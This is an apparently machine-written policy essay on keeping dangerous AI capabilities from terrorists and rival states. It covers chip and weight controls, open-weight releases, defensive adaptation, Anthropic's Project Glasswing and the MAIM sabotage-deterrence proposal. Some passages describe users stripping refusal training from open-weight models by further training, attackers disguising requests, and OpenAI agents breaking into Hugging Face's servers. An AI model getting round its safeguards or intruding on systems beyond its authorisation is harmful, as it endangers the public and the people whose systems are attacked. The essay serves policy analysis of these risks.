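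The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a single technology. One model may help a hospital repair its software, a laboratory design a vaccine and a terrorist plan an attack. Withholding the model from everyone to stop the terrorist would also deny it to the hospital and the laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose alternatives to withholding models altogether: controls on the chips that developers need for training, the weights that training produces, and the service through which people use the finished model.

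### Keeping track of chips

Hendrycks and colleagues call the control of chips "compute security", and its nuclear precedent is the control of fissile material. Hendrycks made the comparison on a podcast, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical, hard to make, essential to the final product and available from only a few suppliers.

Under the proposal, exporters of advanced chips would need a licence, and the government would keep records of where the chips went. Buyers would have to report when they resold or moved chips. Inspectors could then compare the records with the chips in a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to have built-in location checks. Such a check could time a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres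 of the server. A chip outside its approved area could stop working.

These measures could prevent a hostile group from secretly assembling enough chips to train a frontier model, but few terrorist groups could do that anyway. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a group can rent chips in someone else's data centre. Smugglers also get past the controls, and Amodei describes chip smuggling to China as rampant.

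Chip controls are more useful against terrorists indirectly, because they limit how many developers can train a dangerous model and therefore how many could leak or publish one. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that keeping chips from China makes it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

### Guarding the weights

Information security means protecting model weights from hackers, spies and dishonest employees. Governments have long protected nuclear weapon designs in much the same way, by classifying documents, vetting staff and limiting who may see what. But a thief with a bomb design still needs fissile material, while stolen weights are a finished product that requires only enough chips to run. Stealing a model's weights can therefore do more damage than stealing a bomb design.

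Good security should stop most criminals from stealing model weights. It is less likely to stop the intelligence service of a major power, but a small terrorist group would benefit from that theft only if the state then passed the weights on or lost them.

Developers can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training a new model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in July 2026 that foreign developers had sent American models hundreds of millions of queries for this purpose, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'*. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A terrorist group could hardly run an operation of that size, but if a company did and then published its new model, the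 group could download it.

### Safeguards on models in use

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. They can also check who their customers are, so that a vetted virologist gets answers that a stranger does not. Biology and nuclear weapons both offer precedents for such controls. Many firms that make DNA to order check both the customer and the order. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons so that a thief would struggle to set one off.

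A company that runs the model on its own computers can sometimes catch misuse. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

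Some attackers get past safeguards by disguising what they want, while others choose a developer with weaker safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026). The standard was strict, because a single complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject counted as failure. The test measured whether a model provided what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists were using the models.

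Criminals, on the other hand, clearly use hosted models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) finds that most documented criminal use of AI has involved models that companies run themselves. This is evidence that the companies' safeguards fail to stop some misuse. Misuse of hosted models may also be easier to document, because a company can study the logs of its own service, while nobody else sees what a criminal does with a model on a private machine.

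Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. The safeguards on those models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Identity checks could reduce this problem, but someone has to vet defenders before an emergency.

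### How one open release defeats two of the controls

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, information security can no longer protect them. The safeguards also become much less effective. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to a user who runs a private copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can get around it by training the model further, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

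In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, open-weight models in their original form did about as well as closed ones, but every model whose safeguards had been removed failed. One small Meta model scored about 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. That model dates from 2024, and safeguards matter little if a model has little dangerous knowledge. The concern is what happens when developers publish much more capable models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but matches the frontier in some areas.

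The calculation for the ten attackers also applies to developers. If ten companies could each train a dangerous model, and each had a 5 per cent chance of publishing its weights in a given year, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did so, and the other companies' caution could not undo the release. Chip controls might keep the number of such companies low, but they would do little to stop a small group from running a model once its weights were published.

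It does not follow that governments should ban open-weight models. Amodei opposes a ban and regards open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wants mandatory pre-release testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Developers may also find ways to make open weights safer, and he cites research on training models in separable parts. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models strengthen defence. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objects to the nonproliferation approach itself, arguing that dangerous capabilities get cheaper to reproduce and will spread anyway.

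### An aim that rivals could share

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists because terrorists threaten all of them. An engineered pandemic that started in one country would soon reach the others. If the United States and China both keep a dangerous model from terrorists, neither falls behind the other, and neither has to suspect that the other's restraint is a trick.

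Those who make this case cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, which the US Congress created in 1991, as a precedent. The United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet Union, which had recently been its main enemy. It did so because a warhead that went missing in Russia could end up anywhere.

Holding back a rival state is a different aim. China can't be expected to help the United States deny it chips, because the policy is meant to put China at a disadvantage. Amodei separates the two aims. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he wants chip controls to prevent it. Whether China publishes its weights is irrelevant to that fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that it trained in secret for its army. His second concern is misuse by terrorists and criminals,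 which he wants to address with testing everywhere. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, because it would be in China's own interest.

Several Chinese scholars have said similar things. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes two from Tsinghua University, neither of whom was speaking for the government. Xiao Qian named the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing risks, and Sun Chenghao listed terrorist misuse as a subject for joint work.

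A rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models would hurt China more than the United States. Almost all of China's leading models are open, and it uses them to build its position at home and abroad, while the strongest American models are closed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that China would see American pressure on this point as a backdoor attempt to hold it back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has already said that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models. Russia faced no such choice under Nunn–Lugar, because it did not want to give its warheads away and the United States was paying to guard them.

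### Support from officials

The aim briefly became official policy in May 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Bessent said the two countries would agree on practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed that the countries would hold a dialogue on AI but did not describe its scope.

The dialogue has since moved towards other subjects. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Describing the plans for November, Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing models before release, keeping humans in command and warning each other of serious incidents. The account of his speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should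 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention non-state actors, though shared testing methods could still help against them.

The general concern has broader support than the full programme. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible possibility. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) finds that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI to malicious groups.

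The US government has adopted parts of the programme. It restricts chip exports, mainly with China in mind. An executive order of 2 June 2026 also directed agencies to set up a review of models before release, which is voluntary for companies, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. But US policy on open weights goes against the programme. A Biden administration rule published in January 2025 controlled the export of some closed weights but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that he wanted more open models, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

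In the government's most forceful intervention so far, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 and limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Approving each user can help keep out terrorists, but a nationality test can't do much, because some terrorists are American.

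## The case for accepting spread and strengthening defences first

Some people who share Hendrycks and colleagues' fear of AI-assisted attacks reject their remedy. They expect terrorists and criminals to get dangerous capabilities sooner or later, and want governments to use the time before then to build defences. In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that the danger is real, but thinks that trying to keep capable models from such groups indefinitely would fail and would considerably restrict people's freedom.

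### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two things a policy can aim at. One is a frontier target, which moves because it consists of whichever models are the most capable at the time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target, and it can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. That group stays small because training the best model keeps getting more expensive.

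A fixed-capability target does not move as the best models improve. The ability to help a novice make smallpox is equally dangerous in the world's best model and in the five-hundredth best. The cost of reaching that level falls every year as chips and training methods improve. In an invented example, if the first model to reach it costs $100 million to train and the cost then falls by 90 per cent a year, the cost is $100,000 after three years, which a small business could pay, and $1,000 after five. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

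She compares this to a world in which building a small nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first inspectors could watch enrichment plants and large shipments. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way, which is one reason controls on fissile material have remained practical.

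The comparison explains why she expects indefinite denial to become more invasive and less effective. If ten groups try to evade the controls and inspectors catch 99 per cent of evaders, they will probably catch all ten. If 10,000 try, the same inspectors will miss about 100. To get back to the original risk, they would have to catch 99.999 per cent, and they could hardly do that without monitoring private computers.

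Toner still accepts that chip export controls can limit how many developers train frontier models, though she considers them useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. She limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with that problem.

When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she also favours. They disagree mainly about what should happen when the delay ends. If a good defence is ready by then, there is little reason to impose ever more intrusive controls. If no defence is possible, a government may reasonably keep imposing them, because even imperfect controls reduce the number of attempts. Her argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for engineered viruses, though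 someone with a cheap model would still need a laboratory and materials to make a virus, and governments can control those separately.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes organising policy around the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Much of the work she suggests involves no AI. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems about the attacks they are likely to face, and plan how the economy would recover from a major one. Against pandemics, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and pay for antivirals that work on many viruses. She offers these as a sketch and says she is an expert in neither field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly defines adaptation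 as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Stockpiling masks fits this definition because masks still help when everyone has the dangerous model, but locking up the model's weights does not fit it.

Defenders can also use frontier models. Some people conclude that the best model will always protect against weaker ones, so only the frontier matters. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. A frontier model may design a vaccine for a virus that an older model helped to create, but somebody still has to manufacture the vaccine.

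Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, as they already do when they keep frontier models private and comparable open models follow later. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before the first dangerous model exists. For example, companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. By April 2025, Toner thought the forecast was already clear for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

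Suppose a clear forecast comes six months before a capability first appears, and the capability becomes widely available a year after that. Defenders then have 18 months to prepare. If they need 30, society is exposed for a year. Delaying the spread by six months would halve the exposure, as would a forecast six months earlier if someone acted on it.

If the same capability spread after one month instead of twelve, society would be exposed for almost two years. Toner concedes that her strategy might not prevent a catastrophe if progress is very fast, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. A buffer could also end abruptly if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still prefers adaptation to indefinite denial, but there is little sign of the several large and urgent projects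 she calls for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested.

### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a related view in 2023. He urged people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and called this "defensive acceleration". Good defences can replace some controls. The blog The Course Correct gives the example of machines that make DNA, which are hard to regulate. If everyone could easily get vaccines and treatments, a terrorist who had such a machine would find it much harder to start a pandemic.

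Toner starts from a specific danger and a deadline, and she expects governments to do much of the work. Buterin proposes a lasting preference about what to build, and he favours defences people can use without trusting a central authority. His approach depends less on forecasts. Filtered air, for example, protects an office from viruses nobody predicted. But his approach makes nobody responsible for ensuring that a small water company installs its updates before attackers get a better model.

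The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation more strongly than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may hold capable models, everyone depends on those models and is exposed to the same flaws, and fewer outsiders can study the risks. They would rely mainly on defences outside the models, such as email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave plenty of time to adapt. Their case depends more on slow change than Toner's does, because she recommends preparing urgently in case progress is fast.

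The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the American response to Mythos. It warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and draw money and political attention away from fixing weak infrastructure. The concern about attention is more convincing than the one about money, since reviewing a handful of models should cost far less than modernising thousands of water systems.

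### When openness helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the conditions under which publishing a dangerous capability makes people safer. None of the writers in this section claims that it always does. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and critics objected that security researchers publish software flaws so that people can fix them. Whether that reasoning applies to AI depends largely on whether a fix exists, how quickly it can spread, and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway.

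Software flaws fit all of these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, because that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing the flaw therefore gives them little information they could not have found, and it helps defenders a great deal, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

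The case for accepting spread and relying on defences is weak for pathogens. There is still no vaccine against HIV, and existing vaccines have to reach people one at a time. Few terrorists could work out how to make a new virus without help, so a published method might give them an ability they would otherwise never have had. Knowing how an attack works also doesn't always help with defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is no use to someone building a bunker.

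Many cases lie in between. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the fix meant replacing the locks in each building. Old power and water systems are also harder to fix than a web browser. Some uses of AI are harder still to defend against, because they exploit habits that people want to keep. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which a software patch can't remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

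Publishing a piece of knowledge most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. A skilled spy agency may not need the publication, and an amateur may lack the skill to use it. Publishing model weights similarly helps people who could run a model but couldn't afford to train it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument for openness that somebody else will publish anyway, because every developer could use it to excuse a release. They ask instead what rule the whole field should follow. Their approach weakens the claim that spread is inevitable. While a dangerous model costs millions to train, most attackers will get it only if a developer publishes or loses it, so a rule that bound all developers could keep it from them. The rule would no longer stop attackers once training cost $1,000 and they could make their own models. Getting every country to adopt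 it would also be difficult.

### Project Glasswing as a head start

Anthropic put the idea of a head start into practice with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find zero-days (flaws known to an attacker but not to those who could fix them) and write programs to exploit them. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not release the model to the public, and launched Project Glasswing to give selected defenders access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

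In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, the company released Fable 5, which passed risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic kept for vetted users.

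It is hard to say exactly how long the head start lasted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 surpassed Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, though OpenAI also kept its strongest hacking abilities for vetted users. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quotes the co-founder of a security company as saying at the time that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a British government estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking tasks by only four to seven months.

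Defenders found many flaws in the time they had. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. Repairs to these projects were much slower.

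The table compares Anthropic's figures for open-source software from May and November. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of its public dashboard posted on Openwall (2026), a computer security site. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
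| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Although the share of flaws patched doubled, the number awaiting repair tripled. In November, the security company VulnCheck gave a harsher assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

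Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why VulnCheck counted 217 patched flaws and Anthropic counted 629. Anthropic included every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck used a narrower status in the ledger. Anthropic's count rose by 208 between September and November, so repairs had not nearly stopped, although VulnCheck's figure of 15 might suggest they had. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may partly explain its sharp tone. Even on Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no patch.

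Some of the reported flaws are not dangerous, and some are not flaws at all. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. By November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The size of the backlog therefore overstates the danger, but maintainers still have to read all the reports to find the useful ones.

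Mozilla fixed its flaws quickly; it owns its code, employs programmers and can update its users' browsers. Volunteers could not keep up, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A longer buffer would help them only if somebody also paid for checking and repairs. At launch, Anthropic spent mostly on use of the model, with up to $25 of credits for each dollar donated, although partners can also use the credits to write patches. In June the company said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

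A patch also has to reach the machines that need it, and attackers can learn from its release where the flaw is. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Once attackers have such a model, an operator that takes a month to install a patch may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

Glasswing supports Toner's view that defenders can use a head start, but they had one only because Anthropic withheld the model, which is a temporary form of denial. It is unknown how much safer the project made anyone, because there is no comparable case in which a developer released such a model to everyone at once.

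### The objection that there are many balances

The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, from The Course Correct, challenges the hope that better defences will make the world safer in general. It argues that each pair of opponents has its own balances, and that a defence which helps in one conflict can make another worse.

The essay's example has two rivals, Countryland and Nationplace, either of which might attack. The balance is the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, so a high ratio favours defence. It is 3:1 when Countryland attacks, because Nationplace is mountainous, and 1:6 when Nationplace attacks, because Countryland is exposed. The compound balance is the product of the two ratios, 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2.

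Countryland has to spend $3 on attack for each $1 that Nationplace spends on defence, and $6 on defence for each $1 that Nationplace spends on attack. Nationplace has the advantage in both cases, and a larger one when it attacks and Countryland defends. Each side's money therefore goes relatively further on attack, even though one of the two balances favours defence. This does not mean that war would be worthwhile. Countryland would still have to outspend its rival three to one, and the author accepts that who attacks first depends on circumstances not included in the number.

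Suppose Countryland now builds walls on its borders, which moves its balance as defender from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance with Nationplace becomes 3 × 1, or 3:1, and both sides have more reason to stay on the defensive. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them because the disease might spread back across the border. The walls reduce that danger, so an attack on Countryland becomes more attractive. If the compound balance between Stateground and Countryland is now 1:50, the geometric mean for the whole system is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4, which favours offence.

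The 1:50 ratio is invented, and the author concedes that nobody knows how to average such ratios. But the mechanism is real. Missile defence raised the same worry in the Cold War, because it can make striking first safer for the country that has it.

The best reply is that the compound balance matters only when either side might attack. The essay's author accepts that the roles of attacker and defender are fixed in some cases, such as a lone terrorist with a biological weapon. A hospital that repairs its computers does not become more likely to attack a ransomware gang, and the gang has no reason to strike early out of fear of the hospital. Only one balance matters there, so improving it only helps. Toner's proposal is about this kind of threat. The author adds that a well-resourced terrorist group may be different, because a government might want to attack it first.

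The objection has more force between great powers, where the effect of a defence depends partly on who gets it. A patch for Linux protects servers in Beijing as well as Washington, while a vaccine that one country keeps for its own people could make a biological attack safer for that country to launch. Early access to a model like Mythos produces patches that eventually protect everyone, but until a rival has installed them, whoever holds the model may know how to break into that rival's computers.

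## The case for deterring rival states by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

Better patches and vaccines do little to reassure a government that fears a rival state will use advanced AI to dominate it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 to address this danger. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks AI dominance, in the hope of deterring anyone from starting one. The proposal concerns great powers, mainly the United States and China, not terrorists.

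### Why great powers might sabotage each other

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superintelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They think a state that alone possessed it could quickly invent weapons its rivals could not match, perhaps including a missile defence that made their nuclear forces useless. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other country, including its allies. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the developer to keep control or lose it.

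They expect such a lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Suppose one country starts a recursion six months before another, and its research then runs ten times as fast as before. By the time the second country starts, the first has made five years' worth of progress at the old rate.

Rivals would also have the means to interfere, so a bid for dominance invites sabotage. Frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would slow a developer down.

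Critics doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could stay competitive by stealing American models, and that states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that dominance may require a very large lead. A state with AI at an imagined level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If so, governments could tolerate small leads, but they would have to judge this before anyone knew how much advantage a lead gave.

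Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction that states will sabotage AI projects that threaten them, whatever anyone recommends. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default. The other part of MAIM is a proposal to organise these threats so that they deter rivals instead of starting wars. Someone can accept the prediction and still think the proposal would make matters worse.

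### The escalation ladder and its safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder of escalation. The lowest rung is espionage to learn what a rival state is building. The next is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then physical attacks on the data centre, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

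Starting at a low level of escalation gives the rival time to back down. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because a developer that blames a software bug for its failed training run learns nothing about what the other side will tolerate.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other which activities would provoke which response, so that no state crosses a threshold by mistake. They would put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They want enough transparency for a rival to tell a project aimed at dominance from one that serves ordinary customers. They also advise states not to harden their projects against attack in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A state that is about to make its project impossible to stop gives its rivals a reason to attack before the hardening is complete.

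The same authors who advise against hardening also want to protect model weights from thieves, and these aims conflict. Moderate security might serve both by keeping out criminals but not a major intelligence service. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most experts place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. But a company that improves its security can't easily show a foreign government that it is only worried about criminals.

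### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the usual term for the superpowers' vulnerability to each other in the Cold War, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | An attack, which is usually obvious | Progress towards a capability, which comes by degrees |
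| When a state responds | After the attack | Before the rival has the capability |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Disables the project |
| What each side protects or exposes | Protects its retaliatory forces, for example in submarines | Leaves its AI projects open to sabotage |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr says that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the standard response to a threatening project.

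Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction and compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects someone to wreck its project has less reason to begin. In their view, MAIM also has to last only some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. The comparison with Iran supports their case less than it may seem to, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, while both China and the United States do.

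The ABM Treaty is a closer parallel to the rule against hardening, because it left the superpowers' cities exposed to each other's missiles. But under MAIM the exposed data centre is also the thing the rival fears, which was not true of the cities. Leaving it exposed reassures a rival that it can stop a bid for dominance, but also makes sabotage easier for a rival that simply wants to hold the country back.

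### The problem of observing progress

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither the United States nor China can rely on knowing this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model built with much less money and hardware than leading American models required.

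A breakthrough might also happen faster than an intelligence agency can report it. The agency must watch many laboratories, some of which spread their work over several sites. Spying can itself cause trouble, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also steal the secrets needed to catch up. Arnold adds that states at risk of sabotage have good reason to hide their progress and spread false information about it, which makes everyone's estimates worse.

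Satellites solve only part of this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that satellites can detect the construction of data centres but are unlikely to distinguish those used for AI from others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier missed four sites, all drawing less than 10 megawatts. Training a frontier model takes far more power than that, so finding the largest sites may be easier than learning what they are used for.

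Even fairly accurate intelligence can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 project in 20 is dangerous, and that an agency flags 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 200 projects, 10 are dangerous and 190 are harmless. The agency flags 8 of the dangerous ones and 19 of the harmless ones, so 19 of its 27 alarms, or about 70 per cent, are false. It also misses 2 dangerous projects.

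If the government waits for a second, independent source of the same accuracy to confirm an alarm before acting, the share of alarms that are false falls to about 23 per cent, but the share of dangerous projects it misses rises from 20 to 36 per cent. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how many projects are dangerous. If half were, only 11 per cent of alarms from one source would be false. Few developers can train a frontier model, so the proportion of dangerous projects among those worth watching could be well above 1 in 20, but no government knows what it is.

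Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects anyway, and that agreed transparency would give those agencies better information. They are probably right about the spying, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage has an extra reason to act on an uncertain warning, because ignoring a violation would make its next threat less credible.

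### The search for a red line

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state will carry out its threat. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. That state must also be able and willing to act, and the threatened harm must exceed what the rival hopes to gain. Finally, the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

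In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical moment. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have set a red line at a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation entirely on their own. David Abecassis objects that this process might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for other states to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that with enough transparency states could set an earlier line.

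They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold.

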